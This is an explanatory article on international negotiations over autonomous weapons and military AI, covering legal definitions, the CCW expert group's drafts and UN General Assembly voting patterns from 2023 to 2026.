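# Why small and middle states favour binding rules on AI weapons and major powers resist them

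## Autonomous weapons, military AI and the bodies that could regulate them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. UN documents usually call these lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. Governments have discussed since 2014 whether such weapons need their own rules. Most say they want a treaty, but a few heavily armed states, including the United States and Russia, prefer voluntary commitments or existing law.

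### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target and destroys itself in the strike. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, describes it in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). A crew can launch it without knowing where any target is. It picks up radar emissions and compares each signal with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars. If it finds a match, it dives, but it breaks off the attack if the radar stops emitting before the strike. People have still made much of the decision, because they judged hostile radars to be lawful targets, built the library and set how close a match must be, but nobody chose the particular radar that the Harpy hits.

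Official definitions of autonomous weapons differ less than the disputes over them suggest. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) compares several. The US Department of Defense describes a system that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, uses nearly the same words. A June 2026 draft by the chair of the UN's expert group in Geneva included a third verb, "identify", which the group had dropped in May 2025 and restored that December. Every extra verb gives states a possible way to avoid the definition. If a weapon counts only when it identifies, selects and engages targets by itself, a state could give a person a token part in identifying them and declare the weapon exempt.

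The expert group settled on a working definition in September 2026. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, stated for the record that the definition depends on what a system is capable of. The group had considered tests based on design purpose or primary function but did not adopt them. In den Bosch also said that a weapon falls outside the definition if the attackers send it against a specific group of targets they have picked out themselves, such as one enemy formation. It falls inside if they name only a class of target and leave the weapon to find members of that class. By that reasoning, the Harpy is an autonomous weapon.

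A weapon can be autonomous without artificial intelligence. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship, entered service with the US Navy in 1980, and Sari counts more than twenty other states that have since adopted it. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) notes that some classifications include even landmines. AI matters because it could let weapons cope with cluttered places and changing circumstances, where civilians are more likely to be. It is uncertain how far this has happened in practice. *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, a Reuters report published in The Standard in August 2026, mentions anti-missile systems on warships and no known use against people, while campaigners point to growing reports of autonomous weapons on the battlefield.

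Military AI is a much wider category than autonomous weapons and covers all military use of artificial intelligence, from supply and maintenance to wargaming and intelligence. The part closest to weapons is decision support, software that gives a person information or advice, including advice on whom or what to attack. Blanchard and Bruun, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, compare decision support with autonomous weapons by dividing an attack into four phases: setting goals, finding targets, carrying out the mission and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons act only in the third phase, while decision support can play a part in all four, though its use in setting goals is still mostly an aspiration. One example of decision support is an Israeli system, reportedly named "Where's Daddy?", which uses phone location data to alert its operators when a chosen person reaches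 a given place. A human then decides whether to strike.

That difference affects how mistakes kill people. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by decision-support software causes harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. The need for a person to act gives some protection, but it is weak where operators trust the machine more than their own judgement and become what Blanchard and Bruun describe as passive approvers. The line between the two kinds of system is not always clear. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to fire at a target the system has selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system fires on its own.

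### The rules that already apply

International humanitarian law governs how parties to a war may fight, whatever weapons they use. Three of its rules often come up in the debate on autonomous weapons. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objects, never at civilians who are taking no part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful, and to choose means and methods that limit civilian harm. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, sets out these precautions.

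No government in the Geneva talks disputes that this law covers autonomous weapons. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that the expert group affirmed this in its first report, in 2017. The law is harder to apply, because the crew that launches a Harpy can establish beforehand that hostile radars are lawful targets but cannot know which radar the weapon will find or who will be standing next to it. Sari presents the ICRC's view that the attack begins at activation, so the people responsible must satisfy themselves at that moment that every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time in its operation, will be lawful. They can do so honestly only if there are tight limits on targets, area and duration.

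Sari disagrees, arguing that the duty to verify applies to the specific thing under attack. Some of the checking therefore has to happen after launch, and a weapon that finds its own targets gathers and matches the information itself. If the law required a person to make every such judgement before activation, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, a conclusion the ICRC itself does not accept. Sari would have designers build compliance into the weapon, for instance by making it break off whenever a strike would raise a question it cannot assess. Both positions start from the same existing law but lead to quite different limits on how armed forces may use these weapons.

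### What makes a rule binding

International rules bind states mainly through treaties and custom. A state that joins a treaty owes the duties in it to the other members. A practice becomes custom when it is general enough among states and widely accepted as law, and it then binds even states that never signed a treaty containing the rule. The duty to verify targets is in Additional Protocol I, and lawyers also generally treat it as custom. A state that breaks a binding rule commits an internationally wrongful act and bears legal responsibility for it, though enforcement is often weak.

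A government that endorses a voluntary declaration and then ignores it may lose credibility with its allies, but it breaks no law. The United States published a declaration of this kind, on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, in November 2023.

Diplomats watch the wording closely for this reason. The automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) shows that In den Bosch removed a whole paragraph from the expert group's draft late in the September 2026 session. Some delegations would not accept "shall", which implies a treaty, and "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. France pointed out that the text was not a treaty. Türkiye put on record that it read "must" in the report as describing only existing obligations, and only for the states that had them.

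### The two-tier approach

Most proposals for new rules would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest, which diplomats call the two-tier approach. In the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the prohibited tier includes weapons that behave unpredictably and weapons that target people directly. The remaining weapons would face limits on the types of target and on the area, duration, scale and situations of use. A Harpy looking for radars over open sea would probably stay lawful under this scheme, but the same airframe would not if its software looked for human figures.

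Two-tier proposals differ, however, on what the first tier should prohibit. The ICRC would ban every autonomous weapon that targets people directly, even a model whose maker could show good results, because it judges the risk of unlawful harm unacceptable. A narrower first tier would prohibit only weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, and the expert group had already concluded in 2019 that states must not use those. A government can therefore support the narrower version without giving up any weapon it may lawfully use today.

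### Geneva and New York

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty adopted in 1980 that now has 128 parties. The convention is a framework, and its prohibitions are in protocols that the parties add to it. Each protocol binds only the states that accept it. Protocol IV, from 1995, bans lasers designed to blind people, and the ICRC cites it as proof that states can prohibit a weapon before its use spreads. Supporters of binding rules on autonomous weapons want another protocol of this kind.

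Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that 76 states favour opening treaty negotiations, 70 of them among the 128 parties to the CCW. Those 70 would win a majority vote, but the parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal or withhold its agreement until the wording is softened.

In 2013 the parties to the CCW agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts, and such meetings took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016. At the end of 2016 they created the Group of Governmental Experts, which is open to all parties and also admits other states, international organisations and campaigners. By 2018 the group was considering four options: a treaty, a political declaration, further discussion of the human role and existing obligations, or no new legal measures. It could not agree on recommendations in 2021. In November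 2023 the parties gave it a new mandate, which the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2025) reproduces. The group was to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Because the mandate left the type of instrument open, governments that wanted a treaty and governments that did not could both accept it.

In den Bosch turned the mandate into a "rolling text", a draft that changed from session to session. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) carried the standing caveat that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, and passed it to that conference, the CCW's periodic review, to consider in November.

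The UN General Assembly decides by majority, with one vote for each of its 193 member states and no vetoes. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on weapons resolutions before the full Assembly does. These resolutions are recommendations and do not themselves oblige states to change their weapons. They can show how many governments support a proposal, and the Assembly can use one to open treaty negotiations outside the CCW, though any resulting treaty would bind only the states that joined it.

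The Assembly also has a wider agenda than the CCW. In December 2024, on the First Committee's recommendation, it adopted resolution 79/239, its first on military AI, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Before that, multilateral discussion of military AI had covered only autonomous weapons, according to *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and Its Implications for International Peace* from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR).

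### Major, middle and small states

Here, "major", "middle" and "small" roughly rank states by military power. The major powers are the United States, Russia, China and India. Small states, such as Costa Rica and Kiribati, have little or no armed force. Middle states are all the rest, a wide group that includes both Austria and Türkiye. France and the United Kingdom are at the top of this group and fit it poorly, because they have nuclear weapons and permanent seats on the Security Council. Population is a poor guide to military power. Israel has about as many people as Austria, but The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report, groups it with the United States and Russia among the big arms producers.

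Those three opposed binding rules at the November 2026 review conference, which agreed on two more years of talks and left open the legal status of any result. Around 100 countries, most of them with few or no autonomous weapons, had wanted a binding instrument. The split may well arise because strong states would give up more under a treaty than weak ones, but that does not explain why some middle states side with the major powers, or what a small state would gain from a treaty that the best-armed countries refuse to join.

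## How states voted at the United Nations from 2023 to 2026

The General Assembly has voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons every year since 2023, with Austria as its main sponsor. These votes include more than sixty states that never joined the CCW, so they cover far more governments than the Geneva talks. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsor a separate resolution on military AI, and in 2025 Mexico introduced one on AI in nuclear command, control and communications systems.

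The First Committee votes on each draft in October or November, and the full Assembly usually votes on it in December. Every member state can vote both times, so the two results for a draft differ mainly because some delegations miss one of the votes.

| Subject | Vote in | Date | For-against-abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | First Committee | November 2023 | 164-5-8 |
| Autonomous weapons | General Assembly | December 2023 | 152-4-11 |
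| Autonomous weapons | First Committee | November 2024 | 161-3-13 |
| Autonomous weapons | General Assembly | December 2024 | 166-3-15 |
| Autonomous weapons | First Committee | November 2025 | 156-5-8 |
| Autonomous weapons | General Assembly | December 2025 | 164-6-7 |
| Autonomous weapons | First Committee | October 2026 | 163 in favour |
| Military AI | First Committee | November 2025 | 163-5-5 |
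| Military AI | General Assembly | December 2025 | 167-5-5 |
| AI in nuclear command | First Committee | October 2025 | 115-8-44 |
| AI in nuclear command | General Assembly | December 2025 | 118-9-44 |

The committee figures for 2025 come from the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025), which names the states on each side. The Assembly figures for that year come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Other accounts sometimes differ slightly. For example, the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* gives 166 yes votes in committee on military AI, three more than the official list.

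### Who voted no on autonomous weapons

The first resolution built on a joint statement that 70 states had made in the First Committee in 2022, according to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC jointly called for new international law, and the Secretary-General wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. The resolution was much more modest, asking the Secretary-General to report on governments' views and putting the subject on the next year's agenda.

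Even so, Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against the resolution in committee. China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates abstained. In the Assembly vote in late December, Niger abstained instead, and ten fewer states took part than in committee.

The 2024 resolution went further by arranging talks in New York, the first on this subject open to every UN member. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* gives the committee result as 161 in favour, 3 against (Belarus, North Korea and Russia) and 13 abstentions. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* attributes the higher Assembly total of 166 to yes votes from Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada. The United States voted yes, as it had in 2023.

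In 2025 the United States, under a new administration, voted no, as did Belarus, Israel, North Korea and Russia. Israel had abstained in 2023. Argentina, Burundi, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye abstained in committee, and Burundi then voted no in the Assembly.

Other governments moved towards support. India, the only major power besides Russia to vote against the first resolution, voted yes in 2025. So did Mali, Niger and the United Arab Emirates, none of which had supported the text in committee in 2023. China, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye abstained in both years.

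In October 2026, 163 states voted for the resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. That is seven more than in the 2025 committee vote and one fewer than in 2023.

The number of yes votes in the Assembly rose from 152 in 2023 to 166 in 2024, but 17 more states took part in the second vote. If abstentions count as taking part, the share voting yes stayed between 90 and 93 per cent in all six votes from 2023 to 2025. The more informative changes were in which states made up the small group that voted no or abstained. In 2023 that group included India but not the United States, and by 2025 it included the United States but not India.

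### What the resolutions ask for

In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/57, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Its four operative paragraphs, the numbered ones after the preamble, set out what the Assembly wants done.

In the first, the Assembly calls for an approach that covers legal, technological, ethical, humanitarian and security questions, and "encourages States to conduct further exchanges". In the second, it stresses that the matter is urgent and that more states should join the CCW. In the third, it calls on the CCW's parties to work towards finishing the expert group's set of elements "with a view to future negotiations". The fourth puts the item on the following year's agenda.

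The resolution does not prohibit any weapon, open treaty negotiations or set a date for them. Its only decision, in the fourth paragraph, concerns the Assembly's own timetable. The preamble mentions a legally binding instrument only in "noting" that the Secretary-General has called for one. A government could accept every line of the resolution and still oppose a treaty in any later negotiations.

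The military AI resolution is similar. In 2025 it set up informal exchanges in Geneva for states to discuss the Secretary-General's report on the subject and what to do next.

Mexico's resolution on nuclear command uses much stronger language. The NPT Briefing Book's *80th Session of the UN General Assembly* (2026) reproduces the text, in which the Assembly "demands" that states keep human control and oversight over the systems that command nuclear weapons, including any that use AI, until they have eliminated those weapons. The resolution is legally still a recommendation. Unlike the other two texts, however, it sets out how nuclear-armed states should run their own arsenals, and it drew many more abstentions.

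### Votes on single paragraphs

Any delegation can ask for a separate vote on part of a draft. In 2025 the committee held eleven such votes on the autonomous weapons text, and they show governments' objections in more detail than the vote on the whole text does.

The paragraph on "future negotiations" passed by 135 votes to 5, with 13 abstentions, while the entire resolution passed by 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions. Most of the difference in yes votes came from fifteen states that did not vote on the paragraph but then voted for the resolution. Another eight (India, Japan, Latvia, Lithuania, Nepal, Paraguay, Romania and South Korea) abstained on the paragraph before voting for the resolution. Poland and Nicaragua voted for the paragraph but abstained on the resolution.

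Of the four major powers, Russia and the United States voted against that paragraph, and China and India abstained. India voted for the resolution as a whole, so it supported continued discussion but not the one line about negotiating.

The United States voted for the paragraph of the text saying that international law applies to autonomous weapons, and for the first operative paragraph, on a comprehensive approach. It voted against the mention of the Secretary-General's call for a treaty, against future negotiations, and against putting the item on the next year's agenda. It was the only state to vote against the paragraph recalling the 2025 New York consultations. It objected to the process leading towards a treaty and to the Assembly's part in it.

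Russia alone voted against the opening paragraph, which only recalled the two earlier resolutions. China, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye abstained on all eleven paragraphs, so their votes do not show which passages concerned them.

Nine states, including China, India, Israel and Russia, abstained on the sentence about international law, and none voted against it. They may have abstained because the sentence names international human rights law as well as humanitarian law. No government in the Geneva talks disputes that humanitarian law covers these weapons.

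### The nine nuclear-armed states

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Their votes are useful to examine because Mexico's resolution applies directly to them, while the resolution on autonomous weapons applies to any state that has or wants those weapons. The table gives their committee votes in 2025, from the UN General Assembly's official list.

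| State | Autonomous weapons | Its paragraph on future negotiations | Military AI | AI in nuclear command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | No | No | No |
| Russia | No | No | No | No |
| Israel | No | No | No | No |
| North Korea | No | Abstained | No | No |
| China | Abstained | Abstained | Yes | Abstained |
| India | Yes | Abstained | Yes | Abstained |
| Pakistan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Abstained |
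| France | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| All nine (for-against-abstaining) | 4-4-1 | 3-3-3 | 5-4-0 | 0-6-3 |
| All other states (for-against-abstaining) | 152-1-7 | 132-2-10 | 158-1-5 | 115-2-41 |

Four of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for the resolution on autonomous weapons and four voted against it. Of the other states that took part, 95 per cent voted yes and only Belarus voted no. Nuclear-armed states were therefore much more likely than the rest to oppose the resolution, but France, the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan all supported it.

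None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for the text on nuclear command, and France and the United Kingdom, which had backed the other two texts, voted no. In 2022 both governments, together with the United States, had said publicly that they would keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their refusal to have the Assembly demand this of them need not mean that they want machines to launch missiles.

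Support was also lower among states without nuclear weapons, at 73 per cent. All 29 NATO members without their own nuclear weapons abstained, as did Japan and South Korea, which rely on American nuclear protection. These 31 allies account for three-quarters of the abstentions by states without nuclear weapons. Belarus, where Russia says it has stationed nuclear weapons, abstained too. Australia voted yes, although it also relies on American nuclear protection.

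On autonomous weapons, 27 of the same 29 NATO members voted yes, and Poland and Türkiye abstained. The contrast suggests that governments' votes depend a good deal on whether a text affects weapons they possess or rely on for protection, which fits the idea that states resist rules on weapons they have and welcome rules on those they lack. But this evidence comes from a single session, and it doesn't explain why France and the United Kingdom, which both have advanced arms industries, voted for the paragraph on future negotiations.

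Unlike the four states that opposed all three texts, China voted for the resolution on military AI and abstained on the other two. The resolution it supported calls only for states to meet and talk, and its scope is so broad that it puts no particular weapon at risk of restriction.

### What a yes vote proves

A yes vote on autonomous weapons shows that a government is publicly willing to keep the subject on the international agenda, but it is weak evidence that the government would sign a treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a count from the middle of the November 2026 review conference, a few weeks after 163 states voted yes in New York. At least 65 of those 163 states were therefore not among the 98.

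Even fewer states are ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. Automated Decision Research, the same campaign's monitoring arm, counted just over 70 in *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Only 42 had joined Brazil's statement supporting such negotiations in September 2025, so this group grew quickly in a year when the Assembly totals hardly moved. Both counts come from campaigners who want a treaty and so have a reason to count generously, but both are still far below the number of yes votes.

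The United States could vote for the 2023 and 2024 resolutions while preferring voluntary commitments to a treaty, because neither resolution required it to choose between the two approaches.

A no vote can also be hard to interpret. In the same committee session, the United States cast the only votes against the resolution on the treaty banning nuclear tests, which passed 172-1-4, and the report of the UN's own Disarmament Commission, which passed 168-1-0. Only the United States and Israel opposed a resolution on preventing an arms race in outer space. The US vote against the resolution on autonomous weapons may therefore partly reflect a general dislike of UN disarmament work. Its votes on the separate paragraphs are better evidence of its views on the weapons themselves, because it accepted some paragraphs and rejected others.

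Tonga and Venezuela sponsored the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons but are missing from the committee's roll call, so the yes total understates the support for it. Ukraine did not vote on that resolution either, although it voted for the one on military AI and abstained on the one on nuclear command. Recorded votes can also be mistaken. Canada told the secretariat after the vote on the Disarmament Commission's report that it had meant to abstain.

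The records contain at least one apparent error. The UN Digital Library's entry for the adopted General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons lists Russia and China among its "additional sponsors", the states that add their names after others have submitted a draft, but Russia voted against the resolution and China abstained. The entry also cites the record of the Assembly's 51st meeting, although the vote took place at the 52nd.

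The same list of added sponsors includes Guatemala, Mexico, the Philippines and Venezuela, which the UN General Assembly draft of 14 October shows were sponsors from the start, and Colombia, which had already signed up in committee. The library's separate entry for the UN General Assembly draft does not include Russia or China among the added sponsors. The most likely explanation is that a cataloguer attached the sponsors of another resolution to this one, so the list is no reason to think that Russia ever backed the text.

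Lawyers sometimes treat Assembly votes as legal evidence, because a long run of them can help to show that states accept a practice as law, one of the two requirements for customary international law. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice accepted that resolutions can be evidence of this kind, but found that those condemning nuclear weapons fell short, partly because many states had voted against them or abstained.

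The resolutions on autonomous weapons have far fewer opponents, but they contain much less that could become law. The closest the 2025 text comes to a rule is a line in its preamble against using weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. The expert group had already ruled out using such weapons in 2019.

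## What states argued in the Geneva expert group

The General Assembly's resolutions leave the content of any rules to the expert group in Geneva, where governments have had to state their positions in something close to treaty language. Since 2022 they have submitted rival drafts, which differ on whether existing law is enough, what counts as an autonomous weapon and how much control people must keep over one. The group's chair, In den Bosch, spent 2024 to 2026 trying to combine those positions into one text.

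### Whether existing law is enough

Russia opposes new rules on autonomous weapons. In its working paper for the 2024 session (CCW/GGE.1/2024/WP.2), it argued that humanitarian law already applies to them in full. It held to this position in September 2026 at a meeting to prepare the review conference, where, according to the United Nations automatic transcript, its delegate saw no "convincing arguments" for additional restrictions or prohibitions and thought that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm from attacks. Russia accepts that human control helps armies obey the law, but wants each state to choose the "specific forms and methods" of that control.

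The United States has been more willing to propose written texts. In 2022 it and Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom proposed a set of principles and good practices. In 2023 the same states and Poland tabled draft articles, which looked much more like a treaty and contained both prohibitions and regulatory measures. The prohibitions came from existing humanitarian law, however, and would have covered weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or cannot be used lawfully for some other reason. This narrow version of the first tier would take no weapons away from an army that already obeys the law.

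Supporters of a treaty wanted to go further. Argentina, Costa Rica, Nigeria, the Philippines and other states, most of them Latin American, drafted a sixth protocol to the CCW, "Protocol VI", which would have prohibited weapons that operate without meaningful human control. In 2023 Pakistan proposed its own legal instrument, citing international security as well as humanitarian protection. Austria worked largely through joint papers with states such as Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand, and favoured a two-tier approach that would ban weapons outside human control.

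These drafts would treat the Kargu-2, a small attack drone from the Turkish company STM, differently. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had sent such drones after retreating fighters, and that the drones could attack without a data link to their operator. STM has said that an operator must approve each strike. If the panel was right about the capability, the American-led draft would still have allowed the drone, because a commander could lawfully send it against an isolated trench with no civilians nearby. Russia's approach would allow it too. Under Protocol VI, its users would probably have broken the law by launching it with no means of watching or stopping it. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people directly would prohibit it wherever they used it.

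In den Bosch summarised the case for new rules in a Reuters report that ThePrint carried in March 2026. Humanitarian law places duties on states and individuals, not on machines, and supporters of a treaty think this leaves a gap in accountability. Opponents can reply that the commander who launches the weapon is still responsible, and the expert group's drafts repeat that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. This reply addresses who owes the duty, but it does less to solve the practical problem of proving that a particular person was at fault when no person chose the target.

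Austria argues that without binding rules, each state will interpret the law for itself, producing what its delegate called a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Sari and the ICRC start from the same treaty article but disagree over when an attacker must verify a target, which suggests that this is a real risk.

By the final session, the dispute had shifted from whether to add new law to what existing law requires. The July 2026 draft report included a ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects in attack their users could not anticipate and limit. The ICRC held in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that this clause merely put into practice the long-standing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. On that reading, governments that think existing law is sufficient had no reason to object to the clause.

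The United States did not object to the draft's structure. According to the United Nations transcript for 3 September, its delegate thought that most of the remaining work concerned "how the current text addresses the law", and noted that delegations belong to different treaties. The United States, India, Israel and Türkiye are all outside Additional Protocol I, which spells out the ban on indiscriminate attacks in detail. According to the next day's transcript, Türkiye said that accepting the draft did not mean it regarded these formulations as settled customary law. The group dropped the prohibition before it adopted the report. Brazil complained afterwards that the result fell short of what humanitarian law already requires.

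### Definition as a bargaining tool

A government that wants few limits on its weapons can oppose a ban or support a ban on weapons that nobody makes. China's papers contain the clearest example of a definition that would allow the second approach.

In 2018 China listed five features of a lethal autonomous weapon: it carries a lethal payload; no human intervenes or has control at any point in its task; nobody can stop it once it has started; it kills regardless of conditions and targets; and it learns from its surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations. In a 2022 paper China called weapons of this kind "unacceptable" and proposed to prohibit them. It classed autonomous weapons as acceptable if they stay under human control and people can suspend them at any time.

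A weapon must have all five features to fall under the prohibition, and it is hard to find one that does. The Harpy attacks only signals that match its library of hostile radars, so it does not kill regardless of target. Sailors can switch off a Phalanx. Even an anti-personnel landmine, which nobody controls after laying it and which cannot tell a soldier from a child, would fall outside the prohibition because it does not learn. China could therefore support a prohibition in these terms without giving up any known weapon.

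Russia has described autonomous weapons as uncrewed systems "other than ordnance" that carry out missions without any involvement by an operator. Russia could reasonably argue that this excludes the Harpy and the Kargu-2 as munitions, since both fly into their targets and explode. An uncrewed armoured vehicle that chose its own targets and returned afterwards would still count as an autonomous weapon.

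The American-led draft of 2023 defined autonomous weapons much more broadly than China's proposal, in terms close to the Pentagon's own definition. It would have covered the Harpy and a Phalanx in automatic mode. But its prohibition was narrow, so both weapons would have remained lawful, subject to limits on such things as area and duration. A state that owns a Harpy would be in much the same position under either proposal, even though the Chinese one classifies almost no weapon as autonomous. A government's definition is therefore a poor guide to its position unless the reader also knows which rules would apply.

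The chair's drafts defined autonomous weapons broadly. The December 2025 version, which the GGE on LAWS discussed the following spring, defined an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. That phrase would cover a Patriot battery, even though its radar, control station and launchers sit on separate vehicles. A weapon still counted even if an operator had set the parameters of its targets, as with the Harpy's library, or if its users employed it only to damage objects.

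Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reported for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will on an online meeting that In den Bosch held in January 2026. In den Bosch had removed a passage defining "lethal". He had also added the line about target parameters to reassure those who feared that the verb "identify" would narrow the definition, but a few participants were not reassured.

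The group's final definition depends on what a system can do, so a Patriot air defence system seems to fall within it even when its crew fires manually. The group rejected a test based on primary function, under which the system's owner could have argued that manual firing was the main purpose and automatic firing an extra. The chair's statement for the record matters because delegations could read the text on its own in more than one way. Colombia wants future negotiations to build on that statement as well as on the report.

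The definition leaves room for later exclusions, however. The December draft allowed for "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems", and Türkiye relied on a similar clause in the final version when it called the definition merely descriptive. The United States counted agreement on the definition as one of the group's two main advances and praised the definition as flexible. States that had wanted narrower wording could accept this one partly because it commits them to little.

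### What kind of human control

The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013, and many supporters of a treaty adopted it. The United States prefers a phrase from its military policy, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That policy permits autonomous weapons, contrary to many news reports, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out.

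"Control" suggests that somebody can affect what the weapon does while it is working, whereas "judgment" can be exercised entirely before launch. An officer who decides that a stretch of coast contains only hostile radars, and then sends a Harpy there, has exercised judgment, so the American wording allows the Harpy. Whether the officer has meaningful control is debatable, since the Harpy attacks the radar it finds without anyone's approval. If meaningful control requires a person to approve each target, it rules out the Harpy and also a Phalanx in automatic mode, which has only seconds to stop a missile. If it requires people to set adequate limits beforehand and supervise where they can, both could be allowed.

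Because the phrase could be read in many ways, treaty supporters could gather many governments behind it, but military lawyers had reason to worry about how a court might later interpret it.

The chair's compromise was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a background paper he wrote about it and a separate paper on the "human element" from a group of states including Bulgaria and Denmark. The compromise allows the amount of control to vary with the setting. A Phalanx on a warship in open water would need little beyond a crew that watches it and can turn it off. A Harpy might be acceptable over a desert front but not over a city, where an air-defence radar could be next to a block of flats. The weakness is that, unless the rules go into detail, the state using the weapon will decide what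 the context requires. Such wording could leave Russia the national discretion it prefers.

Under the December 2025 draft, states "should" ensure human judgement and control through measures that included limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and number of attacks. Another measure was to prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human involvement, including by learning in real time. The Harpy would have met that condition easily because its crew loads its target library before launch. The measure would mainly have affected future weapons that rewrite their own targeting in flight. The draft also called for users to be able to deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" for it to be able to destroy or disable itself. Because of the "and/or", a weapon that nobody could call back would still pass if it destroyed itself at the end of its search.

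The wording changed again in the adopted report. At the September preparatory meeting, many delegations, including the United States and Brazil, referred to "control and human judgment". Their descriptions no longer included "context-appropriate", and "control" now came before "judgment". Read strictly, "human" now describes only the judgment, which might allow a government to count technical safeguards as control. Human Rights Watch still reads the report as affirming human control, as most people would. Italy's delegate described control and judgment as something people exercise "directly or indirectly".

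Türkiye was more explicit, stating that these references set no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. On that reading, the Harpy would not be banned.

### From the rolling text to the September 2026 report

The group's 2023 report gave it little to build on. The report concluded that states must meet their existing obligations throughout the life of these weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023). At the second session of 2024, In den Bosch introduced the rolling text, but Stop Killer Robots (2024) thought the session achieved little. The text then guided the group for the rest of its mandate, which allowed 30 days of formal meetings in total.

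The text had become fairly detailed by December 2025. It prohibited the use of weapons that could not comply with humanitarian law, required human judgement and control, and listed precautions for the whole life of a weapon, such as testing in realistic conditions, training operators and reducing bias in data. Human Rights Watch still objected, in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), that the draft presented legal reviews of new weapons as something states should do "in addition to their legal obligations". Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires many states to carry out such reviews.

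Another argument concerned the paragraph on making and acquiring prohibited weapons, which allowed states to keep a minimum number for training and developing countermeasures. In den Bosch had taken this exception from the Convention on Cluster Munitions, the 2008 treaty that bans those weapons. Critics answered that the convention attaches reporting duties to its exception, while this draft did not.

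In den Bosch deleted this paragraph on 3 September 2026, the day before the session was due to end, because of a disagreement over "shall" and "should". The deletion removed both the loophole and the duty not to manufacture, stockpile or transfer weapons that nobody could lawfully use. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the loss.

Switzerland described the text that remained that morning as a "minimum substantive basis" and warned against removing more. Belgium's delegate thought that "the only way to build from here is up". The Russian delegation welcomed progress but wanted further fine-tuning, and the next day's changes went well beyond fine-tuning. On Friday 4 September, the chair suspended the meeting and asked delegates to stop the clock and return at 7:30 p.m. According to Human Rights Watch, the session ended in the early hours of 5 September, although the official date of adoption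 is the 4th.

The table compares the December 2025 draft with the adopted report, as delegations and observers described the latter in the days after its adoption.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
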